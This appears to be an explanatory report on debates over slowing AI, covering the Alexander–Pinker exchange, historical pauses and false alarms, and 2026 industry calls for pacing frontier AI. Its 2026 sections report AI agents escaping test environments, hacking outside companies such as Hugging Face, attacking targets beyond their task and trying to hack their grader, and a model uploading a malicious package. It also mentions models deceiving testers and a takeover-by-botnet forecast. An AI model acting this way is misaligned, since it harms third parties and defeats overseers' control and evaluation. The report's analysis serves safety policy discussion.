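He also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Later models learned to add and also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

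This is a proper answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to AI. Pinker's record is also fair evidence, because his view of intelligence led him to forecasts that failed. Neither point shows that a more intelligent system would be dangerous, which needs a separate argument. When Alexander adds that Pinker is "just being stubborn", he is again describing Pinker rather than answering his argument.

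Pinker's point about experiments is stronger than his forecasts. A machine that has to test its ideas in the physical world can't master that world by thinking alone. Alexander partly agrees, though the two men's tone suggests a wider disagreement. *My AI Opinions* lists the need for practical tinkering as a reason technology might advance slowly even after AI surpasses people.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones. He then gave Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three, and observed that a Marco Rubio presidential nomination had lower odds on betting markets.

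Pinker's opening is misleading about what Alexander expects. Pinker writes that Alexander has given no dates, but that the scenario's authors thought 2027, "about six weeks from now", the most likely year. He adds that their median dates were somewhat later, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Alexander does give dates in *My AI Opinions*, which Pinker cites for the one-in-five figure. In the future Alexander thinks most likely, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031, people lose the ability to stop it around the late 2030s or early 2040s, alignment research succeeds, and nobody dies.

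Opening with the scenario also makes the general worry look sillier than it is. Any detailed story about the future is very unlikely to come true exactly. A 20% risk could be spread over hundreds of such stories, each of which would sound absurd. Alexander is partly responsible, because he helped publish the scenario. Vivid stories raise concern, as Tabi Ward and colleagues found, but they also give critics something specific to mock.

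*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, describes several more clashes between Alexander and Pinker. The score, two and a half points to one for Pinker, is a joke, but the summary is useful. The table draws on it for the questions about odds, dependence on people and suffering.

| Question | Pinker | Alexander | Did they answer each other? |
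|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such a thing as greater intelligence, which AI could keep gaining? | Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems | Abilities tend to rise together, and AI keeps improving | Yes, with evidence |
| Do numerical odds of extinction mean anything? | They are "moods with decimal points" | Calculation is still worthwhile | Partly, though Pinker's phrase is also a put-down |
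| Does AI's need for chips and electricity protect people? | Yes, because people supply both | No, because people will hand over control | Yes, and the dispute is about how people will behave |
| Should anyone worry that AI might suffer? | The concern is "depraved" | Doubters resemble surgeons who operated on infants without anaesthetic | Partly, since Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside a model, but both also condemn the other side |
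| Has Pinker argued fairly? | He has attacked ideas, not people | His writing has been "dishonorable" | They contradict each other, and neither answer bears on the danger of AI |

Alexander partly concedes that probability estimates of the risk are "moods with decimal points". In *My AI Opinions*, he calls one of his own estimates "hand-wavey". But calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate, and a much more confident one than 20%. Someone who distrusts the numbers still has to decide whether the risk is large enough to act on.

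According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They may not fully agree, since Robbins also reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds as the alternative if alignment research fails. For now, Alexander wants limits on computing power, while Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability is of little use after a disaster that leaves no one to sue. The choice between these policies therefore depends largely on how likely an irreversible disaster is, which Pinker and Alexander could debate without using the word "doomer".

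## Earlier pauses, false alarms and ignored warnings

People on both sides of the AI debate also argue from history. Those who want to slow down cite the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974, or the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Sceptics cite the Year 2000 computer bug and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. The US government's pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous comes up less often, although it is the closest of these cases to a government-ordered slowdown.

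### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that part of the work after talking to colleagues. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), researchers began ringing Berg for materials and describing "some kind of horror experiment" that they had hardly thought about.

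In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

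As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 journalists. An overwhelming majority voted to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research in the field, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the strictest laboratories, which had airlocks and required staff to shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*. Only about one in 100 million of these bacteria would survive outside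 the laboratory.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) looked for lessons for people worried about AI and found several reasons why the pause held. The field was small, and its most eminent members had asked for the pause. They had kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Scientists also expected politicians to step in if scientists didn't regulate themselves, and at Asilomar a law professor frightened them by explaining who would be liable for an accident.

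Shared funders also helped, though more with the guidelines than with the pause. A laboratory that broke the 1976 guidelines could lose its NIH grant, whereas nobody enforced the 1974 moratorium. The pause probably owed more to having a clear task and an end in sight. Scientists knew what they were waiting for because the letter had asked for a conference early the next year, a committee to write guidelines, and experiments to measure the hazards.

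The main criticism is that these precautions were needless. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon regretted it, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Later evidence supports him. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) accepted that those who saw no risk had been right, after hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health.

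That doesn't make the pause a mistake. Grace points out that people can reasonably ask for caution without thinking a disaster is likely, and in 1974 there was hardly any evidence either way. The delay was also modest. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, estimates that the conference and the guidelines together set the field back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time.

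Most of that delay came after the pause had ended. Walters blames the guidelines' lack of a clear revision procedure, which made every proposal to relax them look like a violation. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were. An AI slowdown could go wrong in the same way if it stopped researchers from building or studying the systems they needed to understand.

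The scientists also lost control of the alarm they had raised. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium after the mayor warned of monsters from Harvard, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg spent years arguing against restrictions that his own letter had helped to inspire. None of the bills became law, and the NIH relaxed its rules almost entirely by the early 1980s. The alarm didn't lead to a permanent ban, but it took several years of reassuring evidence for political concern to ease.

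Other critics think Asilomar was too narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg defended this by arguing that the safety of planned experiments was more urgent. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, wasn't there. The gap was serious because the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat in those same years, a secret weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference, banned such work but included no inspections.

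Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that weighing the risks against the benefits was "a social decision" that they weren't competent to make. Most of the scientists wanted to get back to work, and Grace found that they tended to think other people's experiments were riskier than their own. AI companies that judge their own models have the same conflict of interest, with far more money involved.

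### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes the ability to spread more easily or cause worse disease. In *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, Akst traces the controversy to two groups that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Their work made headlines in 2012, and flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year.

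In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These accidents made it harder to trust that a more dangerous virus would stay in the laboratory, though neither involved gain-of-function research. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

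Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news", while some virologists argued that it would hinder work on vaccines and the monitoring of new strains. The government exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses and asked for only a voluntary pause in privately funded work and in projects that already had federal money. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent research. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. Some of the ten aimed to infect mice with MERS to test treatments, which suggests that the original rule was too broad.

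The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explains that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) gave 2015 as the expected date, but the government didn't adopt the policy until December 2017. Under the new policy, a health department panel reviews research proposals before the government funds them if the work is likely to create or use an enhanced virus that could cause a pandemic.

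Officials used the three-year pause to commission a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, hold public meetings and take advice from a national biosecurity board, which concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight. But the assessors had too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely a pandemic was. The pause did little to fix that, as nobody used it to run the studies of human error that might have provided the data.

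The new policy did not settle the argument. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that too little work reached it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. The first pause shows that a government can quickly stop risky work that it funds, but working out what to do next took much longer.

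### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published warnings about this in the 1970s. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* says most businesses and government agencies ignored them because the danger seemed too far off. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, revived the subject with his article "Doomsday 2000", which predicted massive disruption, and this time people listened. Slate puts American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, and the world total at $300–500 billion.

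Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger of the Y2K bug. But if the repairs worked, the day would have been quiet whether the bug was dangerous or trivial, so a quiet day was almost no evidence of how serious the threat had been. This is the paradox of successful prevention, in which a warning looks more like a false alarm the better people deal with the danger.

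Looking at places that did less to prepare for Y2K gets round the paradox. In September 1999 a US Senate committee named China, Russia and Italy among the countries most likely to have breakdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Russia's defence ministry had skipped line-by-line checks of its programs for lack of time, according to Nextgov. None of these countries had a disaster. ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* describes Italy's New Year as almost uneventful, though a court clerk found four mafia killers listed for release on 10 January 1900.

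This is real evidence that some of the money was wasted, but the comparison is less damning than it looks:

- Countries that relied less on computers had less to repair. This helps to explain Russia and China better than Italy.
- Countries that started late could use software that American and other companies had already fixed, so they benefited from spending that doesn't appear in their own totals.
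- Some failures stayed hidden. As Deseret News reported, Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that there were more problems abroad than the press had covered, because many people were too embarrassed to mention them.
- The committee may simply have misjudged how well other countries had prepared. It had complained in 1999 that reliable foreign assessments were very hard to get.

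The United States spent roughly in proportion to its share of the world's computers, so the contrast between a panicking America and a relaxed world is also exaggerated. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, says that the country had a quarter of the world's computers. By Slate's figures, it accounted for between a fifth and a third of the world's Y2K spending.

The Y2K bug was real. A British hospital laboratory that had missed it sent more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, because its computer had miscalculated their ages. Similar errors in banking or electricity systems could have done serious damage. Stephen Horn, a congressman who oversaw the federal repairs, argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would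 never have let them waste the money. The spending shows that the boards took the threat seriously, but they also feared lawsuits and could all have been wrong.

The first repairs, to the most important systems, were probably well worth doing, while many of the last ones probably weren't. Nobody knows at what point the repairs stopped being worthwhile because, according to Slate, no government or university studied the question afterward. A slowdown in AI would leave the same uncertainty unless somebody planned for it. Researchers could, for example, record which faults they found and fixed during the delay, and test an unrepaired copy of the model in isolation to see what it would have done.

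### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold, and hot gas had burned past them through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

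NASA had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the O-rings. For a decade the usual explanation for its decision was groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers and engineers had followed their procedures and sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. They came to believe it gradually:

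1. After a flight, engineers found damage to an O-ring and officially recorded it as a possible danger.
2. They investigated, tried a repair such as extra putty, and noted that the backup ring had held.
3. Managers formally accepted the remaining risk, and the next shuttle came back safely.
4. When worse damage appeared, people compared it with the damage they had already accepted and not with the original design, which allowed none.

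Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance. Each step was small, so nobody noticed how far the standard had moved. In an interview with Retro Report, she says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Her paper *System Effects* adds that the shuttle had faults on every mission, so damaged O-rings didn't stand out at the time as they do in hindsight.

The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, a figure that 24 safe flights could not have justified.

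The engineers were right to worry but argued their case badly. The data to support them existed, contrary to the claim in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that they didn't have enough to persuade NASA that it was unsafe to fly. The commission later found that the O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. On the night before the launch, nobody included the undamaged flights in the comparison.

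Waiting for warmer weather to launch Challenger would have done NASA little harm. After losing the shuttle and its crew, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint that had failed. In 2003 seven more astronauts died when Columbia broke up on its return, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years without causing a disaster, and investigators found that NASA had again come to accept a known problem.

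An AI company could easily make the same mistake as NASA. Suppose a model deceives its testers, and the company investigates, finds no harm and releases it safely. If the next model deceives them slightly more often, the obvious comparison is with the last release. A company can guard against this by writing down its limit before testing begins and having outsiders compare every new model with it. NASA's long run of harmless incidents is also a strong reason to investigate minor ones properly.

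### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company released a small version but withheld the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. MIT Technology Review reports that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. Headlines said OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release, but the company itself had described the decision more mildly, as an experiment.

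OpenAI then released the model in stages. Size here means the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was supposed to give researchers time to test for bias and society time to prepare. OpenAI worked with outside partners and published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which reported minimal evidence of misuse. Sophos (2019) reported that OpenAI had still seen "no strong evidence of misuse" when it released the full model that November.

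By then the delay no longer protected anyone. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI acknowledged that even larger models had come out since the summer, but it kept to its schedule to give others an example of a complete staged release. This was useful practice, though it also shows that a precaution can continue after it has stopped serving its purpose.

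People have mocked OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 for much longer than the delay lasted. In April 2026, a commenter in a forum thread started by surprisetalk (2026), headlined *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, wanted a compilation of "all these classic OpenAI moments". Nobody has measured whether the episode made people less willing to believe later warnings, but anyone who already doubts them can easily cite it.

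The critics were right about GPT-2 itself. The model was too weak to do much harm, and its release did not lead to the feared flood of propaganda. OpenAI was closer to right about where the technology was heading, though the harm came years later and was milder than the headlines suggested. People have since used better models to fill websites with automated text, and in 2024 the company reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools in covert influence campaigns, apparently without reaching many more people.

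Staged release has since had mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommend it, but that when Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model leaked within 12 days. A staged release can work only while the developer controls the model and no competitor has built an equivalent.

### How AI compares

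| Case | Who had to cooperate | Money at stake | How easily others could check | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of mostly academic laboratories | Mainly public grants | Fairly easily in open science, hardly at all in secret programmes | New kinds of experiment within months |
| Gain-of-function research | US agencies and the scientists they funded | Research grants | Easily for federal projects, poorly elsewhere | A policy took three years |
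| Year 2000 problem | Nearly every organisation with computers | $300–500 billion in repairs | Owners could test their own systems, but outsiders struggled | A deadline known decades ahead |
| Challenger | One agency and its contractor | The launch schedule and a large contract | Engineers could inspect the boosters after each flight | Years of warnings, then one night to decide |
| GPT-2 | One company, and anyone able to copy it | Very little revenue | Anyone could see what the company had released | Copies within about six months |
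| Advanced AI | Several companies in rival countries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Large data centres are visible, but research on algorithms is easy to hide | New models every few months |

Grace compared Asilomar with AI in 2015 and found, among the main differences, that leading biologists had raised the alarm themselves and had feared an immediate danger. Grace thought AI researchers seldom led efforts on AI risk, and that most of those efforts concerned events at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since shrunk. Hinton and Bengio now give some of the best-known warnings, and many people inside AI companies expect the critical points within a few years.

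The financial difference between recombinant DNA research and AI has grown. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, in 1976, after the scientists had agreed on their rules. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products later weakened support for a ban, and he advises publicly funded scientists to reach an understanding with the public before companies get involved. It is too late to do that for AI, because companies are already involved. Berg also thinks Asilomar succeeded because it finished before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form, but the AI debate already has opposing camps.

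No shared funder could stop the leading AI companies by withholding grants, so an AI slowdown would have to be enforced in another way, such as through law or control over the supply of chips. It would also need better inspection than any of the five cases had. The biologists could trust one another because they published their work and gained little by cheating, while a company or country that secretly kept going during an AI pause might gain a decisive lead. The Soviet weapons programme shows the risk of relying on promises alone.

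Speed is the other large problem. If a new generation of AI models arrived every six months, a review as slow as the one on gain-of-function research would last as long as six generations of models. Most of the preparation, including the tests and the procedure for lifting the restrictions, would have to happen before the pause began.

### Which cases people remember

We can't tell from these five cases how often alarms are right, because people remember the dramatic ones. Asilomar is famous partly because it worked, and Challenger because seven people died. NASA also accepted many faults that never hurt anyone, but no one writes books about those. If engineers had objected to every one, the shuttle would hardly have flown, and most of their objections would have looked mistaken afterwards.

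Failed attempts at restraint are also easier to forget. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases even moderately similar to AI. One was the physicist Leo Szilard's effort in 1939 to keep discoveries about nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, which failed at first because a French team insisted on publishing. A count of attempts at restraint should include the unsuccessful 2023 pause letter and proposals that attracted so little support that historians never wrote about them.

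The sceptics' case also has a selection problem. If people had ignored a correct warning about human extinction, nobody would have survived to record it, so every past prediction of the end of the world was bound to look wrong in hindsight. A perfect record of false alarms about extinction is therefore less reassuring than a similar record for bridges or aircraft, though this is no evidence that the next warning is right.

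A fairer sample would start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. Researchers could take every safety concern that engineers filed in one industry over ten years, or every call by scientists to halt a line of research, and find out how many were justified and what people gave up by acting on them. The results would provide little evidence about extinction, but they could show how often experts' warnings about a new technology are right and whether short pauses usually end on time.

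## Calls from inside the AI industry to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people at rival companies began asking for ways to slow down advanced AI. Their companies had a great deal to lose commercially, unlike the biologists who put off some of their own experiments in 1974. Between June and November they published four main appeals. In the first two they asked for the means to slow down later, in the third they asked the industry to slow down at once, and in the fourth they outlined a law. During those months, the companies held back some models and released others.

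### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote the post. They wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable models, so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that they also proposed a global agreement on how to slow down, with a way to verify that competitors were complying.

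Clark and Favaro were worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which automated AI research no longer needs people. They wrote that nobody had reached that point and that it wasn't inevitable. Their evidence that it was getting closer included a figure from Anthropic, whose engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. This shows how much the work had changed, but it doesn't mean that research was progressing eight times as fast. Engineers with an AI assistant write programs they would once not have bothered with, and they still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

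Clark and Favaro did not promise that Anthropic would use the option. Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, complained that they wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take". In June there was no way to tell whether he was right.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI paused training after the incident.

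Amodei, who runs a rival company, later described what made it alarming. Without being asked, a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Amodei calls them a "fanatically devoted collective", but nobody can know that much about their motives. Many copies of one model, all pursuing the same score, might behave this way without anything resembling devotion.

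Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into real systems while pursuing a goal their developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of AI, which would require agents they couldn't stop.

Amodei forecasts that in 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that developers don't fix the fault in the meantime. The second assumption is doubtful, since the incident gave every company a reason to look for the same fault. Unlike most warnings of this kind, the forecast has a date, so people can check it between March and September 2027. But if companies tighten their safeguards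 and nothing happens, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was overstated, as with the Year 2000 bug.

The incident is harder to dismiss because it was not the only one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also turned out to have escaped internal test environments, in some cases hacking real systems. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei considers the other incidents less severe than OpenAI's. Even so, similar failures at several companies suggest that the problem lies more in current methods than in one company's carelessness.

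### The staff statement: building brakes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its one-sentence request was for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

The signatories made a narrow request for tools, which might include ways to verify what happens inside a data centre and agreements on when to slow down. They addressed one government but wanted an international effort, because a slowdown only in the United States would leave other countries free to continue. Their request concerned automated AI development and had little to do with chatbots or image generators. It included no date, no level of capability that would trigger a slowdown, and no mention of who would decide.

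Their explanation was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the statement that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer and blogger Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

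These signatures mean more than those on the 2023 extinction statement because company leaders were now asking a government to act. Still, the signatures didn't commit any company to anything. Employees and journalists can at least hold a chief executive to what he or she signed, whereas an engineer's signature shows only what that engineer thinks. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people at these companies saw the statement and chose not to sign.

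Because the statement asked only for preparation, people with very different views could sign it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can want a working way to slow AI development as much as someone who puts it at 40%, and they can argue later about when to use it.

Postponing it has a drawback, though. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and international inspection usually takes years to negotiate. If both are true, an inspection system will be ready too late, and companies would have to slow down by some cruder means while governments finish building it. Amodei had complained about this mismatch in speed himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

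The promise of a brake could also make people less careful. A company might feel freer to race towards automated research if it expected governments to step in at the last moment. Nobody has evidence that this happened in 2026, but the risk is a reason for any request for a brake to specify a date or a condition for applying it.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down now

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The essay gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to help build the next generation had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei thought every leading company should treat as though it had happened to them.

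The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can raise legal problems.
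3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. This step does not directly slow AI development, but the other steps depend on it, because a company is unlikely to hold back in return for a rival's promise that nobody can check. According to Johnson, by late November Anthropic had given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to SecureBio and Accenture.

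Amodei also said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. That is an opinion, and it depends on how fast safety work progresses, which nobody has measured. But readers can compare Anthropic's later actions with it.

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that two of Amodei's main competitors supported him within a day or so. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and says that all of them agreed within hours but that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. People who agree with a long policy essay within hours are probably endorsing its direction rather than each of its steps. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed a slower pace in general, but their support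 did not commit them to delaying any particular model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. A leader does gain if everyone slows by the same amount, so it is reasonable to suspect self-interest. But Anthropic's self-interest doesn't explain why competitors who were behind would agree. They may have shared Anthropic's worry, or they may have seen that they would lose nothing by agreeing.

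By the end of the month, six companies had also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The November essay: a speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei published Part 2, which sketches a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists what it would require:

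- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use it internally, instead of waiting until release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory.
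- **A waiting period.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a given level without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block internal training matters most for loss of control, which rules that apply only at release do little to prevent.

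Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but preferred to block training and deployment until safeguards catch up. Johnson reports that he preferred this because a company could then end its own pause by making its technology safer. A fixed limit would slow careful and careless companies equally, but it would probably be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

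Amodei doesn't want the law to weaken companies' existing liability for harm or stop states from going further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks what Anthropic regards as responsible practice is still "woefully inadequate".

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The waiting period is the most original part of the proposal, and it would slow progress less than it seems to. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them.

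A 90-day wait delays research by about 15 days if the new model would have made it 20% faster than the old one did, and by 45 days if the new model would have doubled the speed. The rule therefore has little effect while each model adds only a little speed, and more effect as the acceleration gets steeper, which is when people would most want to slow down.

It would also limit how many generations of AI a company could build in a year. If the company needed each generation to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow about four a year and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly the AI systems worked.

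Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. This still allows up to 26 generations a year, so it hardly limits the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. Amodei says the period may grow.

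Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer almost indescribably small, and considers what would happen if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's trial, with a wait of 14 days per generation, would add up to 12 weeks. The proposed law, with a wait of 60 to 90 days, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits, because research with older models would continue. The proposed law is therefore roughly in proportion to the problem as Amodei describes it, while Anthropic's trial is far too small to solve it.

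Two weeks may also be too short to learn much. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. Both versions also need an agreed measure of "significantly more capable". Without one, a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait.

### What the companies held back

Amodei's essay also announced several delays at Anthropic, and OpenAI had held back a model in September. Anthropic's delays affect different stages of development, though some coverage reported them as one postponed release.

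| What the company did | Reason it gave | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests | Work on later models |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites | Sales and releases |
| Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models | Its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough | Sales of existing models |
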